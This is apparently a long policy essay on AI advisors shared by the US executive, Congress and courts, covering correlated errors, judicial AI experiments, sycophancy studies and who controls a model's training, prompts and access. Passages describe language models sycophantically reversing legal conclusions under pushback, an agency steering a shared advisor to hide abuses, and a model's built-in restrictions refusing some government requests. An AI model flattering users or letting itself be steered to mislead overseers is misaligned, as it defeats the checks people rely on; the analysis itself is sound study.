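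Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known mathematical argument for consulting many people, fits the branches badly for a related reason. It concerns a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and almost certain to be right when the group is very large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why independence rarely holds even when voters never influence each other. Shared evidence, shared concepts or even a hot and noisy room can lead them all to the same mistake, and so can a shared advisor.

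Each branch has a veto, so the other two cannot outvote it, and correlated errors affect such a system differently from one that decides by majority vote. Three careful reviewers who each miss 20% of flaws would miss 10.4% by majority vote. With the good advisor, they would miss 9%, a slight improvement, even though the same advisor nearly triples the failure rate when each reviewer has a veto. Anyone who applied Condorcet's theorem, which concerns majority voting, to the branches could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

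The branches also act in sequence, and they answer different questions. *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* (Vermeule, 2011) treats judicial review, two-chamber legislatures and the separation of powers as ways to get a second opinion before the law changes. A later reviewer can learn from an earlier one, but can also copy it and add little. A common defence of letting courts review agencies is that judges, as non-specialists, may notice what the agency's specialists overlook. A judge who gets the specialists' view from the agency's AI advisor loses some of that advantage. Some institutions guard against copying even within one office. Vermeule describes an unwritten rule at the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law, that a first deputy's draft must be reviewed by a second deputy who was not involved earlier.

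Vermeule assumes that the reviewers want the same thing and differ only in what they know, though he accepts that this is often untrue of legislatures. The three-branch model includes the same assumption, because every branch in it would stop the act if it noticed the flaw. A committee run by the president's party may notice the flaw and still let the act through.

### What hiring can and cannot show

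Economists and computer scientists have studied shared advice most closely in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

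Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under fairly natural conditions the algorithm can be good enough that each firm does best to use it, whatever the other firm does, and yet both would hire better people on average if both relied on their own evaluators. Sharing a ranking hurts the firm that chooses second, because it gets the next name on a list that has already been used, and any error in the list affects both hires. Its own ranking would give it a fresh assessment of the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two jobs to fill. After hiring its favourite, the committee may do better to rank the remaining candidates again the next day than to hire whoever came second.

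The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, sharing the algorithm lowers the total quality of the hires by about 4%. In another, three firms get an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The result also depends on the kind of error in the rankings. Under one standard model of error, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same ranking as its competitor than using a separate, equally accurate one.

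In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the harm (this is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's co-author Jon). Firms that each choose their advice selfishly will together get at least half the value they would get from the best possible choice of advice, however many firms and sources there are. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value to a firm, and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than to reverse them. The loss is unlimited if a source can violate the second condition without limit, which matches the worst row of the table above, where the advisor is certain to miss the flaw. Reassuring results about shared advice tend to assume that the advice is honest and usually right.

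Raghavan himself has become less worried about monoculture, at least in hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that most objections to monoculture are weaker than critics suppose. A shared algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed if the number of jobs stays the same, because two firms can't hire the same person, so one of them has to move down the list. And if every firm relies on one algorithm, a competitor can profit by finding good candidates the algorithm overlooks.

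Neither protection carries over well to branches of government. When one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm has to consider someone else, but when an agency approves a rule, the court reviews that same rule. Hedden and Raghavan's example of film awards is closer to the branches, because nothing stops every award from going to the same actor. Award juries that shared a ranking could all overlook the same people, though Hedden and Raghavan expect competition for viewers to make the juries choose differently. Courts don't compete for viewers, and a judge who finds a flaw that everyone else missed earns nothing extra for it. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice and medicine for later work because those fields are structured differently from hiring.

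The hiring models also add up the quality of many decisions, so a good hire at one firm makes up for a bad one at another. A system of checks is instead meant to ensure that at least one branch notices a serious flaw. In the three-branch model, the average branch improves in the same case where the system as a whole gets worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the harm from a shared algorithm may be hard to notice even while it is happening. This is probably even more true of government, because each branch could correctly report that AI had reduced its own mistakes.

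Hedden and Raghavan take seriously the objection that people who share information may stop trying alternatives too soon. In their simulations, people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option for good. Separate groups are less likely to all make the same mistake, and between them they identify the better option more often. American appeals courts sometimes read the same statute differently for years, which lets the Supreme Court see how each reading works before it chooses. If the judges all started from one model's reading, they would try fewer alternatives.

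Hedden and Raghavan point out, however, that one shared system can combine many separate sources. In their simulations, a single ranking that averaged all the firms' private estimates did better than letting each firm use its own. An AI advisor built this way might have an error rate below the 3.3% at which careful branches break even. But they doubt that such pooling is always practical. Averaging also removes only the mistakes that the sources don't share.

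### If only the executive has good AI

These comparisons all assume the branches would otherwise stay as they are. But if the executive adopts AI and the other branches hold back, their checks may weaken anyway. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy counteracts it. The executive can act as a unit, while members of Congress have to negotiate with one another. The executive also has far more work it can apply AI to.

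In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes how AI could extend a president's emergency powers, make it possible to enforce every law against everyone, flood public debate with government messages, and hide security decisions inside systems that are secret and hard to understand. He thinks the president's control over the executive branch would change most dramatically. A president cannot personally supervise millions of employees, but could train a model on presidential speeches and decisions and have officials check their proposals against it.

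This forecast may overestimate how well the government can use the technology. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith was very sceptical that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it might take a long time, but said even small gains matter when the executive is already so much stronger than Congress.

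Congress's resources partly support that answer. The executive branch employs about two million civilians. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut the House's committee staff by about a third, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed about 140 people to advise it on science and technology. The Government Accountability Office shrank from more than 5,000 employees in 1992 to about 3,300 in 1999, though it has since set up a science and technology team that does some of the closed office's work. Staff numbers are a poor measure of skill, and Rozenshtein gives no figures for his claim that congressional staff lack the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Still, the Congressional Research Service's backlog of thousands of unsummarized bills suggests that Congress has trouble keeping up even with its own output. Courts also have small staffs. A federal appeals judge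 usually has about four clerks, who may have to help review a rule that an agency's scientists and lawyers spent years preparing.

If AI helps the executive more than the other branches, the checks in the three-branch model can become much weaker even when the branches share no advisor. Suppose each branch missed a fifth of flaws before anyone had AI, so 0.8% got past all three. AI then helps the agency produce longer and more complicated rules, and Congress and the court each miss half the flaws. The agency also uses a good advisor to check its own drafts, and misses 15%. Now 3.75% of flaws get past all three.

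If Congress and the court now adopt the agency's advisor, each misses 30% of flaws instead of 50%. But the joint miss rate rises slightly, to 3.9%, because the two branches now tend to miss what the agency missed. If they instead use an equally good advisor whose mistakes are unrelated to the agency's advisor's, the joint miss rate falls to 1.7%, even if Congress and the court share that second advisor. On these numbers, the capacity argument is a good reason for Congress and the courts to have AI, but a poor reason for them to have the executive's AI.

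The balance shifts if the agency is acting in bad faith. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about officials who use AI to break the law. An agency that intends to exceed its powers will not stop itself, so only Congress and the court are left to review it. If each misses half of such abuses, both miss 25% of them. An honest shared advisor cuts this to about 11%, so even the agency's own system would be far better than none. But such an agency is also the most likely to steer the advisor, if it can. If steering makes the advisor always miss the abuse, Congress and the court both miss it 56% of the time. Sharing the advisor therefore reduces missed abuses only if the executive steers it in fewer than about 31% of these cases.

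O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the constitutional balance will require "differential acceleration", which means getting better AI to Congress and especially the courts sooner than they would otherwise have it. They also ask whether courts would still have reason to defer to agencies once AI gave judges comparable expertise. If the model is right, that depends on whether the judges' expertise comes from the agency's own AI system.

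Rozenshtein's proposals include reopening the Office of Technology Assessment, adding AI specialists to the Congressional Research Service and giving judges access to court-appointed experts. Suppose separate human experts improved Congress and the court as much as the shared advisor did, so that each missed 30% of an agency's deliberate abuses instead of 50%. Both would miss 9% of the abuses, compared with 11% with the shared advisor, and the executive could not change the experts' answers by changing a setting. However, experts are slow to hire and cost far more than a software licence, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment to save money.

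## Do officials who consult the same system reach the same conclusions?

The three-branch model assumed that everyone who consults the advisor gets the same answer and, in most cases, that each branch follows it half the time. Real officials may ask the same system different questions and get different answers, or get the same answer and ignore it. A shared advisor makes the branches err together only if its advice to several of them contains the same mistake and they accept it.

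### One system, different answers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus two constitutional questions: whether every ban on elective abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb is unconstitutional, and whether universities may consider race in admissions. They told the models to apply the law as it stood on June 1, 2022, before the Supreme Court ruled on abortion later that year and on admissions in 2023.

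Each model played a Supreme Court justice and answered both questions under four sets of instructions. The first named no method of interpretation. The second called for a liberal approach, in which the Constitution's meaning develops over time. The third called for originalism, which follows what the text meant to the public when it was adopted. The fourth also called for originalism, but explained at length that the original meaning is often unclear and that judges must then turn to precedent, moral reasoning and other considerations.

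ChatGPT and Claude gave the same yes-or-no answer to all eight prompts, but that answer changed with the instructions. With no method, or with the liberal one, both models kept the precedents that protected abortion and race-conscious admissions. With the short description of originalism, they overturned both. With the long description, they again upheld the right to abortion. On admissions, they still overturned precedent according to the article's table of results, but kept it according to the text. Two originalist judges could therefore get opposite answers on abortion from the same system if one described originalism more fully than the other.

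Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counter-arguments that they thought any first-year law student could write. Both models reversed themselves every time. The wording may have encouraged this, since the abortion prompt told the model to consider the new points and "rewrite your decision". Coan and Surden describe their test as an illustration, not a robust experiment, and both models are now more than two years old.

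They attribute the reversals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic traced this tendency partly to training on people's ratings of models' answers, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

A sycophantic system will not bring the branches to one view, because it agrees with everybody, but it can still weaken the separation of powers by leading them to make the same mistake. In the solvent case, the agency's lawyer might ask for the best defence of the rule, and the committee aide for the best attack on it. Each gets a confident memo and becomes surer of their office's position, but both memos rely on the same account of the statute, which leaves out the exemption for small factories. A judge who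 sees the two institutions argue this hard may reasonably assume that they have examined the statute separately, so their disagreement could hide the omission better than agreement would.

The aide's hostile question slightly improves the odds of finding the amendment. Asking for every exemption the agency ignored may turn it up, but only if the model learned about it in training or can find it in a search.

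### Choices the user does not see

A model's answer can also contain decisions that the user doesn't know about. Coan and Surden asked both models whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house without permission under the Third Amendment, which restricts the lodging of soldiers in private homes. The models reached opposite conclusions because one applied the word "soldier" literally and the other did not. Choosing between those readings involves questions that judges argue about openly, such as whether to follow the text or its purpose, whether to use its original or present meaning, and how much weight to give practical effects. Each answer was fluent and well reasoned, and a user who saw only one would not have known that there was a choice. When Coan and Surden asked for several perspectives instead of one answer, the models laid out the competing readings and their assumptions.

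Two models can make the same choice without the user noticing. ChatGPT and Claude both ruled against race-conscious admissions when briefly told to be originalists, although Coan and Surden report a fairly strong academic consensus that such policies fit the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. They suggest that the models had learned to associate originalism with conservative politics and answered accordingly. Justice Clarence Thomas, an originalist, defended the same conclusion in the admissions case itself, so not everyone would call it a mistake. But a clerk who asked for an originalist reading and got a conservative one could not easily tell the difference, and switching from ChatGPT to Claude would not have exposed the substitution.

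Newer tests suggest that prompts matter less when the law is more settled. *Judge AI* used a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Various prompts failed to make the model decide more like the judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, reports that other leading models also tended to follow the law and disregard everything else. It also gave GPT-5 a different case, from an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, in which neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

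*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional criminal cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences differed significantly less from one another than the judges' did. This consistency may benefit defendants, since a sentence should not depend on which judge happens to hear the case. But it could make appeals less useful if the judge who reviews a sentence starts from the same model's suggestion as the judge who imposed it.

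A model's answers also depend on the documents it can search. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked seven models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide real cases on freedom of assembly, and why. When the models could draw on the court's own guide to its case law, both their outcomes and their reasons came substantially closer to the court's. A court and a ministry that use the same model with different document collections may therefore get different answers. If a court wants a model to follow its own reading of the law, supplying good documents may help more than switching models.

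Together, these tests suggest that users of one system will differ most on open questions, where their own views shape the prompt, and least on questions that look settled, where few people think to ask twice. The solvent statute is an example of the second kind, since it looked settled to everyone who read the summary.

### How often judges follow a score

Most research on officials who receive AI advice concerns an older kind of system. Many American courts use risk scores, which use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

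The review's strongest evidence is the first randomized field trial of such a score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they did not wrongly detain or wrongly release people at significantly different rates from judges who decided without it. The 70% figure overstates the score's influence, because judges would often have made the recommended decision anyway. In the three-branch model's terms, the share of cases in which they followed the advisor because it was the advisor could be far lower. In a laboratory experiment that the review also covers, participants changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

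Larger effects appear in Virginia, where judges receive scores meant to divert low-risk offenders from jail. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. The recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. The study covers real sentencing decisions, but nobody assigned the recommendations at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite another study, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in which the influence of sentencing recommendations shrank over time. Judges seem to have learned when to disregard them or lost interest.

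Civil servants show similar restraint. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The experiment with civil servants took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, and the scandal had probably made the participants wary.

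Officials won't necessarily treat language models the way judges treat risk scores. A risk score is a single number, which a judge can compare with their own impression of the defendant in court. A language model supplies reasons, citations and a draft, and it may be a busy official's only source on the point. Disagreeing with a ten-page memo also takes longer than disagreeing with a score, because the official has to redo the research.

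### Judges with a chatbot

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with a language model. The researchers worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 got the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

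Judges trained to use the assistant sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who took only the general course. At the median level of exposure to trained judges, a district resolved about 1,850 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals did not increase. The trained judges' later opinions scored slightly better in an automated comparison, which agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about 71% of the time. The researchers found no sign that the opinions had become more biased on gender or religion.

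The chat records are more useful for assessing independence. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked the assistant to do what the researchers call substantive work: assess the right decision, produce the reasoning, or write an order with little guidance. They did so despite repeated warnings in their training about errors and the need to verify.

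The experiment measured speed and quality, but not whether judges who used JudgeGPT began to reach similar conclusions. Stable appeal rates are not enough to determine this either, because a losing party appeals after noticing something wrong, and a party with a poor lawyer may miss the same omission the judge did. Mehmood and colleagues have roughly 4,000 opinions from before and after the rollout, so it may be possible to study convergence with existing data.

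AI assistance can catch many errors where reviewers are overloaded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 judgments from the Superior Court of Los Angeles in debt cases that the creditor won because the defendant never responded. Four per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% awarded too much, and 32% needed some correction first. The researchers then built an assistant that cites the relevant documents and tested it on 66 law students. With it, the students made up to 62% fewer errors on the requirements that took the most searching, and finished up to 34% faster. The students were not judges, although they had more time than court staff usually do. The audit suggests that the court resembles the weak branches in the earlier table, which gained from a shared advisor because they already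 missed so much.

Drafting is the use most likely to change what people think. In "Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views" (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 online participants to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested text favouring one side. People with an assistant were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved the same way. Many had not noticed that the assistant was slanted.

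All of these participants were lay people writing about something with no consequences for them. A judge who has heard two sides argue for a week should be harder to sway. A legislative aide who uses a chatbot to draft a statement on an unfamiliar bill is closer to the people in the experiment, particularly if the aide's first opinion of the bill comes from the draft. None of these studies included legislators or their staff, which is a serious gap because Congress gives its staff such wide access to chatbots.

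### How AI help changed shared errors in a hospital

To learn whether a shared advisor leads people to make the same mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers and compare mistakes across people. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, did this with medical trainees learning to diagnose lung cancer. The AI, a predictive system rather than a language model, marked a suspicious spot on a scan and estimated the probability of cancer. In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees attended a workshop and then each judged the same 30 scans, of which the AI classified 25 correctly. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have AI help in the workshop, during the diagnosis, in both or in neither.

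The researchers then combined the trainees' answers into imaginary committees of three that decided by majority vote. They compared each committee's accuracy with an independence benchmark, which is the accuracy it would have had if its members' mistakes were unrelated. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least two are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. If they tend to fail on the same scans, the committee does worse than that.

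| AI help | Average trainee | Committee if errors were independent | Actual committee | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 79.7% | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| In both | 81.3% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 2.0 points |

Without AI, committees got only about a third of the improvement that independent members would have brought, because some scans are hard for everyone. AI help during diagnosis made individual trainees more accurate and also brought committees closer to independence, raising that share to about three quarters. A simple account of monoculture predicts the opposite, that sharing a system makes members less independent.

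This seems to be because the trainees did not copy the AI. Those who had its help only during diagnosis disagreed with it 67% of the time when it was wrong, but only 23% of the time when it was right. In the three-branch model, by contrast, each branch followed the advisor equally often whether it was right or wrong. If careful branches instead follow the good advisor half the time when it is right and a quarter of the time when it is wrong, about 0.7% of flaws get past all three, compared with 2.25% before and 0.8% with no advisor. On those numbers, a modest ability to recognize bad advice is enough to make sharing an advisor harmless.

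Trainees could recognize bad advice because they had the scan in front of them. He and colleagues stress this, and contrast it with tasks in which people can paste in an AI's finished text. The researchers also paid the best performers. An official who reads a summary of a statute without opening the statute has nothing in front of them to show that an amendment is missing.

The experiment's accuracy figures also obscure a drop in cancer detection. Trainees who had AI help only during diagnosis raised fewer false alarms, but they caught about 71% of the actual cancers, compared with 79% without AI. A missed cancer corresponds to a flawed act that gets past a reviewer. Trainees who had help in both phases avoided this loss. The committees decided by majority, so their narrower shortfall does not show that three reviewers with a veto each would let fewer cancers through.

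AI help in the workshop alone made trainees better on average but widened the shortfall from 5.1 points to 6.4. A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, found a similar but smaller effect when the workshop AI showed only the spot and its probability. If this carries over to law, a judge who bans AI from chambers may still have clerks who learned to read statutes from the same system and share some of its tendencies. In the second experiment, trainees who used the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it were right on 87.7% of the rest, compared with 77.8% for those who never had it, and their committees were closer to the benchmark. The timing of the help evidently matters, which is relevant to proposals that officials should form their own judgment before consulting AI.

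### Forecasts from three models

Models from different suppliers can make similar mistakes, and people may adopt those mistakes. Spiro (2026) tested both possibilities in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, using questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast.

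The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. GPT-4o and Claude were the most alike at 0.82, and the other two pairs were at about 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro cites earlier estimates of a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, but the average was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of independent judgements.

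This measure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each would miss by the same amount in the same direction, even if all they shared was not knowing the outcomes. Some of the 0.77 must therefore come from events that nobody could have predicted well, and the comparison with people is valid only if the human figures used the same kind of questions and the same calculation. Still, all three models leaned towards "yes" too often, which is a real shared bias rather than bad luck.

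Spiro's next study looked for the models' influence on people. It used 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first after February 1, 2023. The community had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' answers were often closer to the truth, and people also move towards the truth as news comes in. After allowing for this, Spiro found no detectable AI-specific shift (p = 0.36). The best estimate was that forecasts moved about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between them, with a plausible range from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points towards.

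That is weak evidence that AI had no influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that it would have needed around 500 questions to do so reliably. The forecasters were also unusually good. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25, the community scored 0.084 and the best model, Claude, scored 0.161, so copying a model would have made most forecasts worse. The later forecasts could also date from as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, while the three models Spiro used to measure AI opinion did not exist until 2024.

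In a third study, Spiro compared the topics on which people and models were too confident. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were strongly correlated across five topics (0.87). Afterwards the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what would happen if people were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro's own test confirmed that this change could easily be chance, since it rests on five topics and only 60 later questions. Spiro reads the earlier similarity as a sign that models learned their biases from people. If so, an official who consults a model may receive a common human mistake stated with more confidence, and miss the correction that a sceptical colleague might have offered. A shared advisor could plausibly do harm this way without introducing any new error, but data on five topics cannot establish that this happens.

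### Does AI advice wear institutions down?

Experiments that last an afternoon or a few months may miss slower damage. In a draft essay, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that ordinary use of these systems, rather than misuse or bad design in a few products, erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another. In their account, people lose skills when they hand over the tasks that demand them. Automation removes the moments at which somebody would have stopped to object. Colleagues who consult a machine talk less to each other, so the institution loses the arguments through which it adapts.

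The evidence does not support a claim that strong. After working with AI, the medical trainees became better at diagnosis without it, and the Pakistani judges cleared more cases with no measured loss of quality. Judges given risk scores have continued to overrule them. But He and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who got complete solutions to mathematics problems from GPT did worse once they lost access to it. Skill seems to suffer when the system does the work for people, but not when they keep working on the problem themselves. A fifth of JudgeGPT prompts delegated substantive work, which is the kind of use that seems to harm skill. None of these experiments measured isolation, and none lasted long enough to show what happens to a court whose clerks have never researched a question unaided.

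Two American cases from 2025 show courts skipping steps in reaching a decision and then responding to the failure. In July, federal district judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew an order after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion, in a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company, contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Wingate's order, which paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, named parties unconnected to the case.

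Charles Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October to ask whether AI was responsible. In replies that Grassley's office published, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules, and Wingate said a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help with the draft. Both said the documents had gone out before the usual review. One branch had checked another's use of AI, and party loyalty does not explain it, since a Democratic president appointed Neals and a Republican president appointed Wingate.

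Opposing lawyers, not the Senate, found the errors by comparing the orders with the case files, and the inquiry began only after the withdrawals had made news. The mistakes were also conspicuous, since a lawyer notices at once when an order names the wrong parties. If an order had described the parties and precedents accurately but left out an amendment, Grassley would have had no reason to inquire. Wingate's remedy was to have a second clerk review every draft independently, and this will work best if the second clerk does not also consult Perplexity on the same question.

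## Who can change, withdraw or watch another branch's AI advice?

So far, the missing amendment in the solvent case has been an accident. But someone could also deliberately make an AI advisor leave it out, stop one branch from using the advisor, or read the questions that branch asks. If several branches share the advisor, the same person or company may be able to do these things to all of them. In the three-branch model, steering an advisor to miss a flaw made it much more likely that every branch would miss it.

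An AI advisor has four points of control. Training determines what the model learns and how it tends to answer. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see, shapes answers without retraining. Access terms set who may use the model, which version they get and what they pay. Records of questions, uploaded documents and drafts reveal what officials are working on. Who controls each of these depends on how an institution gets its model.

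| | Chatbot run by its supplier | Copy in a cloud account the customer controls | Copy on the institution's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier, though the institution may retrain its copy |
| System prompt | Supplier, with additions by the customer | Mostly the customer | The institution |
| Access | Supplier can cut it off at once | Supplier can refuse new versions, but may be unable to switch off the old one | Nobody outside can withdraw the copy |
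| Records | Supplier, within the limits of its contract | Customer, and perhaps the cloud company | The institution |

### Withdrawing access: the Claude case

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), an executive agency, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 for up to a year. Congress and the courts had to approve it for their own use before buying it through their own contracts at the price the GSA had agreed.

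The $1 offer ended because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that did not involve Congress or the courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, the GSA removed Claude from its purchasing schedule and from its USAi trial service. It also ended the offer for the executive, Congress and the courts, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026).

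Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal court in California put the directive on hold. On 3 April the GSA (2026) restored Claude to the status it had before 27 February. In August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The court then permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). Anthropic later extended the $1 deal to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Shortly before it ran out, the GSA announced a new agreement that gives federal agencies 40% off Claude's usage charges (Wilkinson,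 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

The Pentagon's own ban on Claude has fared better in court. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The California court struck down one designation. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review the other, and it upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. For now the Pentagon may keep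 Claude out of its systems, while civilian agencies, Congress and the courts remain free to use it.

For five weeks, Congress and the courts lost the chance to buy Claude at a low price, but they do not seem to have lost any access they already had. The agencies that the district court lists as having cut off Claude all belong to the executive branch. House rules still allowed Claude in August. House offices and committees made 37 payments for it, totalling $13,160, in the year to 31 March, according to a CNBC analysis reported by Quartz (2026). These were presumably ordinary subscriptions, which the GSA had no power to cancel. Only one judge in the December 2025 survey had used Claude, and there is no public sign that any court had bought it through the offer.

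The Senate's list of approved products, which omits Claude, became public less than two weeks after the president's directive, but the timing is weak evidence that the directive caused the omission. The memo gives no reason for it, and the Senate does not publish its criteria for approval. FedScoop reported that Claude was also not among the products the Senate cleared for limited use in 2023, long before the dispute.

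This loss was arguably small. The GSA had negotiated a discount that the other branches were free to ignore, and a House office can afford a subscription at the normal price. It would have been worse if Congress had come to depend on the offer. Suppose the House Armed Services Committee had used Claude under the $1 contract to investigate military surveillance. It would have lost its discounted advisor because the president had quarrelled with the supplier about military surveillance, and Congress would have had no say. Congress would also have relied on the company to go to court. Anthropic did include a separation-of-powers claim in its lawsuit, which failed, but that claim concerned the president's authority to give agencies the order, not the other branches' access.

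Access also depends on which version of a model a branch uses. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its questions until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. National security agencies have had a separate version, Claude Gov, whose terms permit work such as analysing foreign intelligence. If a committee that oversees those agencies has only the commercial version, Claude may refuse to answer questions that it would readily answer for the agencies' staff.

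### Buying models on political terms

The executive can also try to influence models' answers through the terms on which it buys them. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to factual questions to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

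In December 2025, the White House budget office turned these principles into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04. Suppliers must give agencies documentation about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as information about the system prompt. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

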